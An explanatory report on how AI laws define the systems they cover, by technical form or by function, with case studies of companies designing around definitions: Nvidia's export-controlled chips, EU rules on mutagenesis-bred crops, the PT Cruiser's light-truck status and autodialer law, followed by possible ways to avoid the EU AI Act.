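# Defining regulated AI capabilities by function rather than technical form

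## What does it mean to define an AI capability by function or by technical form?

Every law about artificial intelligence has to state which systems it covers. Legislators can define these systems by technical form, either by naming a technique such as machine learning, in which software infers patterns from data, or by setting a threshold of computing power. They can also define them by function, meaning what a system can do or what people use it for. If a law names a technique, companies can respond by getting the same result with a technique it does not name. A definition based on function can be so loose that it is unclear what it covers. Courts have dealt with this problem in tax law for about ninety years, deciding whether a transaction that fits the words of a statute also deserves the tax benefit.

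### Scope clauses

The scope clause determines whether a law applies. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), later revised to include the EU's 2021 draft AI law, divides scope into four parts: what a law regulates, whom, where and when. The paper focuses on the first, called material scope. The scope clause states that the law applies to AI systems, and a separate provision defines "AI system". A company whose product falls outside that definition has no obligations under the law, however dangerous the product is.

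Laws often build one definition on another. An example is California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models (full text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, from the AGORA archive of AI laws). It defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data that produces general output and can do many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set amount. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

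Changing one number in that chain moves the duties to a different set of companies. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, observes that companion terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often affect who is covered more than the definition of AI does. It also notes that selecting companies by size can miss a small organisation that builds a dangerous model.

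### Six bases for a definition

Schuett sorts the sources of AI risk by how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. SB 53 adds definitions based on a technical input, the resulting harm and the developer as an entity. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the law firm Littler explains to employers, is a working example of definition by use.

| Basis | What decides coverage | Sample wording | Origin |
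|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | The method behind the system | "with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" | The EU's 2021 draft, in Schuett |
| Technical input | What goes into building it | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | SB 53, in AGORA |
| Capability | What the system can do | "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement" | EU data protection guidance, in Schuett |
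| Use | What people do with it | "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | New York City's hiring law, in Littler |
| Outcome | The harm that has happened | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | SB 53, in AGORA |
| Entity | The size of the developer | "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" | SB 53, in AGORA |

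Definitions by technique and by technical input are form-based because they depend on how a system was built. Definitions by capability and by use are function-based and apply regardless of how the system was built. An outcome-based definition depends on the resulting harm. Definitions by entity are based on neither form nor function. SB 53 adds an entity test to a form-based definition so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them.

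Statutes combine criteria of technique, capability and use. New York City's law covers a tool only if it is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI (technique), it issues a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation (roughly, capability), and an employer relies on that output in employment decisions (use).

People use "function" to mean a system's capability, its use or its effect. A system has its capabilities before anyone uses it, so a developer can in principle test for them before release. Use depends on the customer. The same language model may write birthday poems for one company and screen job applicants for another, and the developer may not know which. An effect is what happens as a result, and often nobody can establish it until afterwards. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, O'Shaughnessy (2022)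 suggests that liability schemes aimed directly at anticipated harms can sometimes do without a precise definition of AI. That is an advantage, though the law may help the person harmed only once the harm is done.

Even careful writers mix the three senses. Schuett's list of capabilities includes the ability to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, a phrase from the EU's data protection regulation. He compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. The second clearly carries more risk, but the only difference may be that somebody has connected a payment account to the software. A regulator who tested the software alone would then find the two products identical.

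### One ranking, two methods

Suppose a law requires a bias audit for "machine-learning systems that rank job applicants". An employer uses such a system, trained on its past hiring decisions. It has learned to mark down people with employment gaps, which counts against parents who took time off to raise children. The employer switches the system off and writes a scorecard: three points for each year of relevant experience, five for a degree, minus four for any gap longer than six months. A clerk adds up the points. The scorecard produces the same shortlist, but the law no longer requires an audit.

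The law in this example is under-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out cases its purpose would cover. It would be under-inclusive even if no employer had reacted to it, since another firm may already have been using the same scorecard for thirty years. In a similar case in Britain in 2020, after the pandemic led to cancelled school exams, regulators used an algorithm to derive pupils' grades from teacher assessments and historical data. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, as O'Shaughnessy points out, but it had the bias problems that people usually associate with far more complex systems. A law limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it.

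The same law is also over-inclusive, because it covers cases that do not need regulating. Solely to book interviews, an employer might use a small machine-learning tool that reads applicants' calendars and ranks them by how soon they could start. The law's wording would require an audit of this tool, with little benefit to anyone.

Rewriting the definition by function fixes the first fault but makes the second worse. "Any process that ranks job applicants" covers the scorecard, but it also covers a spreadsheet sorted by typing speed and a manager's handwritten list. A task force that New York City created in 2017 to examine its own automated decision systems ran into this problem. According to O'Shaughnessy, one city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which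 systems should be subject to oversight.

Much depends on which sense of function the drafter picks:

- Capability: "any system able to rank job applicants" covers most spreadsheet programs and every general-purpose chatbot, whether or not anyone hires with them.
- Use: "any system with which an employer ranks job applicants" leaves those products alone until an employer turns to them for hiring.
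- Effect: "any ranking that puts applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex" needs no reference to technology, and it applies only after someone has suffered the disadvantage.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Over-inclusion and under-inclusion are properties of a definition. Avoidance, evasion and avoision are kinds of conduct, and the same employer can illustrate all three.

If the employer keeps using the machine-learning system but tells inspectors that the rankings come from a scorecard, it is evading the law by breaking the rule and hiding the breach. Avoidance means acting in a way that falls outside a rule while obeying its words. An employer who gives up automated ranking and has recruiters read every application has avoided the law in this sense. Few people would object, and legislators may even have hoped for this.

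The scorecard with the old system's behavior built in falls somewhere between the two. Conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose is usually called avoision. The word was the title of a 1979 book, *Tax Avoision*, in which economists noted how little avoidance and evasion differ in economic terms, according to Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance*. In 1996 the legal scholar Leo Katz used the word for acts that Kirkus Reviews' *Ill-Gotten Gains* describes as "hovering in the limbo" between the legitimate and the illegitimate.

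In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. The scorecard meets all three conditions because it involves no machine learning, reproduces the biased ranking, and saves the price of an audit. The economic condition explains why a firm would choose avoision over plain evasion. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance with the EU's AI Act, which gives firms a reason to get out of the law's scope. The Act's fines, which run to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, deter firms from lying about whether the law covers them. The paper's account is mostly a forecast. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the Act had been documented when they wrote, and they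 rely on precedents from other fields.

Everyday usage doesn't always match these definitions. Tax Policy Associates says that in British tax practice, "avoidance" means saving tax through loopholes in a way Parliament did not intend, which is closer to avoision. The wider meaning of "avoidance" is more convenient for comparing laws because it leaves "avoision" as a separate word for cases that defeat a law's purpose.

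Secrecy does not help identify those cases. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, stress that lawyers circumvent laws openly, without deceiving anyone or breaking the law, and that the boundary between circumvention and ordinary legal planning is fluid. One of their examples reverses the hiring case. A manufacturer knows with statistical certainty that its employees will cause some accidents through negligence, for which it would be liable. It replaces them with the best available machine, which has the same accident rate. The accidents continue, but the manufacturer is no longer liable because nobody has been negligent and the machine has no defect.

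Whether avoidance is harmless or counts as avoision depends on the law's purpose, which people can disagree about. If legislators wrote the hiring law because biased rankings kept people from being hired, using the scorecard defeats that purpose. If they were worried that nobody could inspect a trained model's reasoning, an employer who switches to a scorecard that any applicant can read has done what the law was meant to encourage. The words "machine-learning systems that rank job applicants" fit both purposes equally well, so a court or regulator that wanted to stop avoision would first have to determine the law's purpose from evidence outside the definition.

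### Rules and standards

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule is fixed before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges the case. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which substances those were. The difference is one of degree, since a standard becomes more like a rule if it includes a partial list, or if there is a government study that everybody expects the court to follow.

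Form-based definitions tend to be rules, since anyone can read a compute threshold in advance, but whether a definition is based on form or function doesn't determine whether it is a rule. "Ranks job applicants" is function-based and fairly rule-like, while "uses advanced machine learning" is form-based but would require a court to work out what "advanced" means. SB 53's process for revising its definitions leans towards rules. By January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the statute's main definitions. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law will apply, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders could verify it.

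### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

California's criteria overlap with a longer list in Schuett's paper, which he derives from European and American law. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because the EU principle of proportionality forbids measures that go beyond what their objective requires. It should not be under-inclusive, or the law will fail to achieve its aim. It should be precise and understandable, because the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Good legislative practice also requires a definition to be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to still apply as technology advances.

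Schuett then grades the word "AI" and three alternatives. He calls the grading subjective, and a "yes" means that the definition meets the requirement.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technique | Application (use) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
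| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

On these grades the general term does worst, and legislators should not build a law's scope on it. Nothing in the table escapes under-inclusion.

Some of the grades look generous. Schuett considers it easy to determine whether a system is based on a given technique, but New York City needed two sets of proposed rules and two public hearings to settle its hiring regulations, and Proskauer's *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023) lists an expanded definition of the technique phrase among the final changes. The scorecard is also hard to classify by technique. The process is arguably "derived from" statistical modelling if the employer took the point values from a statistical analysis of past hires, but probably not if a personnel manager made them up, even though the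 two scorecards could be identical.

The "yes" for the flexibility of capability definitions is also open to doubt. An influential definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, described AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. O'Shaughnessy notes that this arguably left out systems that generate text and images, and that the EU's drafters added the word "content". The OECD revised its definition after ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, Adams and colleagues report that the definition in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill, needed no update because its drafters had based it on a system's role in decisions. A list of capabilities can go out of date much as a list of techniques can, at least when it lists the outputs that were familiar at the time.

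Schuett's main objection to capability definitions is that a risk rarely comes from one capability alone. Industrial robots and vending machines can both physically manipulate their surroundings, but only the robot is likely to injure someone. Similarly, ranking people is harmless in chess league software but has serious consequences in hiring software. He therefore recommends definitions that combine several elements, such as a regulation that applies to facial recognition systems used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

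The combination makes the definition narrower and more precise, but it also gives a developer more ways out, since a system that fails any one condition is not covered. The elements of Schuett's model differ a good deal in how easily a supplier could avoid them. A police supplier could escape the supervised learning element by changing only the training method, which might take only some engineering time, but to escape the law enforcement element it would have to give up its police customers. Schuett's list does not require a definition to hold up against people who are trying to get around it. His test for under-inclusion concerns whether a definition covers the right cases, and he does not discuss the systems that companies would build in response to it.

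## How have companies redesigned products to fall outside technical definitions?

For decades, companies have redesigned products to fall outside technical definitions. The best-documented recent case is Nvidia, the largest maker of chips for training AI models. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly built versions for the Chinese market that fell just outside the restrictions. Older cases, which have longer legal histories, involve crops, cars and telephone diallers.

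### The 2022 limit on interconnect speed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow the development of AI with military uses. The control covered only chips that met two thresholds (BIS, 2022). The first was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once that constantly exchange results. The second was a processing score of 4,800, which exporters calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

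Nvidia's A100 met both conditions narrowly, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 and a score of 4,992. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processor and a transfer rate of 400. The H800 followed in 2023, a version of the newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 but the same speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI training relies on.

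BIS had anticipated that a company might slow a chip's connection with software that a buyer could remove, so its definition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. But a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so Nvidia could keep a chip outside the definition by giving up whichever feature its customers would miss least.

The redesigned chips were somewhat worse for large training runs, since processors spend more time waiting for data when connections are slow. Engineers can offset part of that delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers scheduled calculations to overlap with data transfers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Working around the limit took some processing power and a good deal of engineering work, but DeepSeek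 still trained a competitive model.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS replaced the definition in October 2023, a year after the first rule. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the interconnect condition and kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), with a clearer method of calculation:

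TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the rate because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. Exporters use whichever bit length gives the highest score. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by choosing a different precision.

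The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones. The top tier of control covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier covered two further groups:

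- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could ship lower-tier chips to China if they notified BIS beforehand and it did not object.

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, except for the H20, for which it uses figures from the trade press. The A100 and A800 figures are for the versions with 80 GB of memory.

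| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Outside | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Outside | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Outside | Outside |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower tier's 2,400 threshold. Its density, measured over 814 square millimetres of silicon, is 2.9, and this also had to stay below 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by using the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabling much of it, since the disabled parts still count towards the area. If the H20 had the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres, it would have fallen into the lower tier.

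The H20 was much less capable than the H100 for training. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100, and Nvidia had to use as much silicon for each H20 as for an H100. The 2023 rule therefore partly worked even though Nvidia had designed around it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card needed a much smaller reduction. It had a TPP of about 5,300, and BIS's exemption for chips outside data centres ends at 4,800. About ten weeks after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the 4090D for China, with 11% fewer cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

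The H20 was also much better at running trained models than expected from its TPP. A language model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it generates text, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, but TPP does not measure bandwidth.

Performance metrics can become outdated even if nobody designs around them. An earlier US measure for computer exports, composite theoretical performance, gave similar ratings to specialised high-performance machines and to systems built from cheap, widely available processors. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that government departments concluded the measure had not kept up with changes in computer architecture, and BIS replaced it. The old measure was too broad because it classed ordinary computers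 with strategically important ones.

### Later licensing decisions

In April 2025, about 18 months after the 2023 rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The new requirement covered bandwidth, a strength of the H20 that the total processing performance (TPP) metric had missed. The government reversed course in July and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

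Policy loosened further in January 2026. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain more powerful chips with case-by-case review. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although its TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800. The change gave Nvidia less reason to build weaker chips for China.

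The January rule also makes it harder to design a chip around the new limits. The more lenient review covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't develop a new one with a TPP of 20,999 to qualify. The rule lists AMD's MI325X as another eligible chip, and its TPP is about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, so BIS appears to have set the limit to fit existing products. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm their specifications.

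### Using chips outside China

Chinese companies don't need redesigned chips if they can use unmodified ones in other countries. BIS noted in its 2023 rule that they were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, two practices that raised different legal questions.

In 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever they operated. Uncertainty about this requirement grew after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued that January. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese companies had then obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. BIS (2026) stated in May 2026 guidance that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion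 Rule and still applied. If Chinese companies did obtain chips this way, the purchases broke an existing rule rather than legally avoiding it.

Renting computing time, by contrast, gave Chinese customers the full capability of the original chips. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy the chips and sell computing time to a Chinese customer without exporting any hardware to that customer or to China. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules in October 2023 but did not adopt a general restriction until November 2026. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from using remote computing to circumvent the existing controls.

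BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips. A client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

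The new control combines several kinds of definition. It measures hardware by TPP, identifies customers by the location of their headquarters, and exempts the use of chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops. A provider can't escape the threshold by dividing a customer's work among data centres that operate as a single network, because the rule counts their capacity together.

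Companies may still try to arrange their business around that wording. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could perhaps rent less than the threshold at each of several unconnected sites, but training one large model across them would be hard without the kind of connection that causes their computing to be counted together under the rule.

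Smuggling is a separate problem from redesign and rental. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The chips were clearly within the definition, so a better definition would not have stopped the scheme, though better inspections might have.

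### Crops bred with radiation and chemicals

Yew and colleagues cite genetically modified crops as a historical precedent for avoision, saying that seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals when the EU began regulating genetic modification. But breeders had used these methods to cause random mutations since the first half of the twentieth century, and EU legislators chose to leave the resulting crops out. The EU's first directive on releasing modified organisms, in 1990, explicitly exempted mutagenesis (the deliberate creation of mutations), and a 2001 directive kept the exemption.

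The definition depended on the method used to alter the plant's genes. Seed companies could use mutagenesis to produce a herbicide-tolerant crop and sell it without the authorisation that a crop with an inserted gene would have needed. Farmers got much the same useful trait, and it raised much the same environmental concerns about heavier spraying. However, mutagenesis can't give a plant a gene from an unrelated species, such as the bacterial gene that makes some maize toxic to insects.

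French farming and environmental groups challenged the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018, 28 years after the first directive. It held that organisms produced by mutagenesis are genetically modified, but that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. Older radiation and chemical methods remained exempt, while newer gene-editing techniques came under the full rules. A company making the same small genetic change could face very different obligations depending on the method it used.

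The European Commission proposed separate legislation for newer techniques in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. Under the deal, gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced are subject to far lighter requirements, unless they have certain traits, including herbicide tolerance. That exception depends on what the plant can do, but it applies only to plants made with the newer techniques.

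### Cars classified as light trucks

Yew and colleagues also describe how Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle, evidently the PT Cruiser, so that regulators would count it as a light truck. US fuel-economy rules at the time allowed this if the owner could remove the rear seats to create a flat floor. The PT Cruiser met that test, although most people used it as an ordinary family car. Yew and colleagues mistakenly attribute the classification to the distance between its wheels.

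Classifying the PT Cruiser as a light truck helped Chrysler because regulators averaged fuel economy separately for cars and trucks. Cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks 20.7. The PT Cruiser used less fuel than most trucks, so it raised Chrysler's truck average and let the company sell less efficient ones. Buyers gave up nothing, and some probably liked the removable seats. In 2006 regulators changed the definition so that, from model year 2012, vehicles with two rows of seats could no longer qualify as trucks by having removable seats. Chrysler stopped making the PT Cruiser in 2010, before the change took effect.

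From 2009, Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats so that it would pay the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vans. It removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. Yew and colleagues attribute this scheme to Chrysler, apparently by mistake.

US customs officials ruled against Ford in 2013, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2019. The lower tariff applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the court considered how Ford intended people to use the vans as well as how they looked on arrival. Ford paid $365 million in 2024 to settle the government's claims without admitting liability. Because the definition referred to design purpose, officials could challenge the arrangement without new legislation, although the dispute took more than a decade.

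### Automatic telephone diallers

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the recipient has agreed to them. It defines the system as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. This definition names both a capability and the technical component that provides it. Damages start at $500 per call, which gave companies a strong reason to stay outside the definition.

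By the early 2000s, many call centres had switched from dialling random numbers to using software that called lists of customers or potential buyers, which was also better for business. For years regulators and some courts still treated these systems as automatic diallers, especially if they worked without human involvement. One supplier, LiveVox, offered a system in which a clerk clicked a button to start each call, and several federal courts accepted that this put it outside the scope of the law on automatic diallers.

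In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the legal definition of an autodialer narrowly. Noah Duguid had received texts about attempts to log in to a Facebook account, although he said he had never had one. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to stored numbers. The court held that this did not make the system an autodialer, because an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. It also worried that Duguid's broader interpretation would cover ordinary smartphones, which can store numbers and dial them automatically.

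After the ruling, companies could automatically call thousands of people from a list without falling under the dialler provision. They lost only the ability to call numbers at random, which few of them wanted. Other parts of the law still gave consumers some protection, including limits on recorded voices and on sales calls to people on the national do-not-call list.

Congress did not rewrite the definition in the years immediately after the ruling, but Florida acted within three months. Its 2021 law covered sales calls made with any automated system "for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers", with no mention of a number generator. That wording brought list-based systems back under regulation and led to many lawsuits against businesses. In 2023 Florida's legislators changed "or" to "and", which limited the law to systems that both select and dial numbers automatically.

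## Which terms in AI laws can be avoided by changing the technique?

AI laws contain technical terms that companies could avoid by redesigning their products, much as Nvidia did with the chip thresholds. The most important is "AI system" in the EU's AI Act, because most of the Act's duties apply only to products that meet that definition. Other terms cover a single practice, such as recognising emotions or screening job applicants.

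### The EU's definition of an AI system

The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software built with a technique listed in Annex I. The list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which people encode facts and rules for the software to reason from; and statistical approaches, search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission add techniques without a new statute.

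Critics objected mainly to the last group, which could have covered routine statistical analysis. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a text that dropped the annex and kept only the first two groups. The European Parliament then proposed wording close to the OECD's definition, which other countries were also using, and the final Act largely follows it.

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after release but doesn't have to. Most software runs on a machine and produces some output by itself, so in hard cases, whether a system meets the definition will usually depend on whether it infers.

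Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the Act, excludes "simpler traditional software" and systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". It also names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. These are two of the three groups from the 2021 annex, now in a less prominent place. A company can't apply the definition without asking how developers built the system, even though the definition looks function-based.

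### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission issued in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, sort examples by whether they meet the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

| System | AI system? | Commission's reason |
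|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Spreadsheet without AI features | No | It follows fixed instructions |
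| Machine-learning model that speeds up a weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method more efficient |
| Forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

The examples don't follow a single principle. The chess program and the expert system both use rules that people wrote, but the Commission lists search methods among the AI techniques elsewhere in the same document. The weather model uses machine learning and is excluded because of its purpose. The Commission also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning.

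In the most commercially important passage, the Commission excludes from the Act systems used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted combination of factors, is a standard method for scoring loan applicants. The exclusion could be read broadly, to cover every logistic regression model, or narrowly, to cover only tools that make such calculations run faster.

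The difference matters because the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, the most heavily regulated category short of a ban. If the broad reading is right, a bank could leave the Act's scope by replacing a neural network with a logistic regression, often with little loss of accuracy, while still deciding who gets a loan. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained within days, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), that the guidelines had not clarified the definition.

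The scorecard for ranking job applicants is hard to classify here too, because the exclusion in recital 12 depends on whether people alone chose the points. An inspector would need the employer's records to find out.

### The text after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition of an AI system. In the article on definitions, it changed only the term "safety component" and added two categories of company size.

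It also added two prohibitions that depend on what a system produces. One bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider can't avoid these prohibitions by switching to another kind of image generator. They also apply to a product intended for something else if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The product must still be an AI system, so the prohibitions don't cover conventional photo-editing software.

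The amendments also delayed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies have had little reason so far to redesign a product to avoid these duties.

### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues sort possible avoision of the Act into three tiers by how much of the law a company is trying to escape.

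In the scope tier, a company tries to avoid the whole law. It can argue that its product is not an AI system, or it can keep the system off the EU market while still earning money there. For example, a firm could run a model outside the EU and send the results to an employee who is also outside the EU, and who makes a decision that affects a European customer. The firm would argue that nobody used the model's output in the EU.

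In the exemptions tier, the company accepts that it has an AI system but claims an exception. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and a firm could label commercial development as research. The paper cites the precedent of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules. The Act also exempts open-source systems, but this exemption does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices.

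In the categories tier, the company stays under the Act but seeks lighter duties. It might present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education, or keep a general-purpose model's training compute or test scores below the level that brings extra duties. Some of these moves are changes of technique. For example, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a user's. Retraining the system on new examples might count as a substantial modification, while getting the same behaviour by writing better instructions into the prompt might not.

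Few attempts to avoid the Act have been documented, so Yew and colleagues argue largely from precedents in other fields, and several of those attempts failed. Defendants in American patent cases claimed that profitable work was experimental use and lost. Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law could not apply to processing on remote servers, and a court declined to dismiss the case. The taxonomy is a good list of what companies might try, but there is much less evidence on what would work.

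### Adding a human sign-off

One method in the scope tier is to put a person between the model and the decision. For a hiring tool it would go as follows:

1. The model reads each application and recommends whom to interview.
2. The employer sends the recommendation to a recruiter, who is free to ignore it and must approve every decision.
3. The employer argues that the process runs partly on a human, and that software which can't act without approval has no real autonomy.
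4. If a regulator or court agrees, the tool is not an AI system and none of the Act's duties apply.

The recruiter may add very little. Yew and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and often pass on its errors and biases. The Act requires high-risk systems to have safeguards against this, but a tool outside its scope would not need them. A company could therefore avoid these safeguards by using a human reviewer.

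The argument will probably fail in this form. According to the European Commission, the autonomy requirement excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. Software that takes inputs from a person and produces a recommendation by itself is independent enough to qualify. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate. The definition also lists recommendations among its outputs, which would make little sense if a person's approval took a system outside it.

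A human reviewer could help more in the categories tier. The EU AI Act lets providers treat some systems on the high-risk list as lower-risk, for instance those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgment itself but must document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see. Hiring tools would rarely qualify, because the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

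Yew and colleagues point out that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies that would apply only if AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Under that test, adding a recruiter's approval might well take a hiring tool out of scope without any change to the tool itself.

### Wrapping a model in rule-based software

Yew and colleagues call their other method "reverse AI washing". AI washing means marketing ordinary software as AI, and in the reverse, a company presents AI as ordinary software. Suppose a language model reads job applications and attaches labels such as "managed a team" or "changed jobs often". A short human-written program then adds five points for one label and subtracts three for the other. The employer shows the regulator the program and says that a human defined every rule in it.

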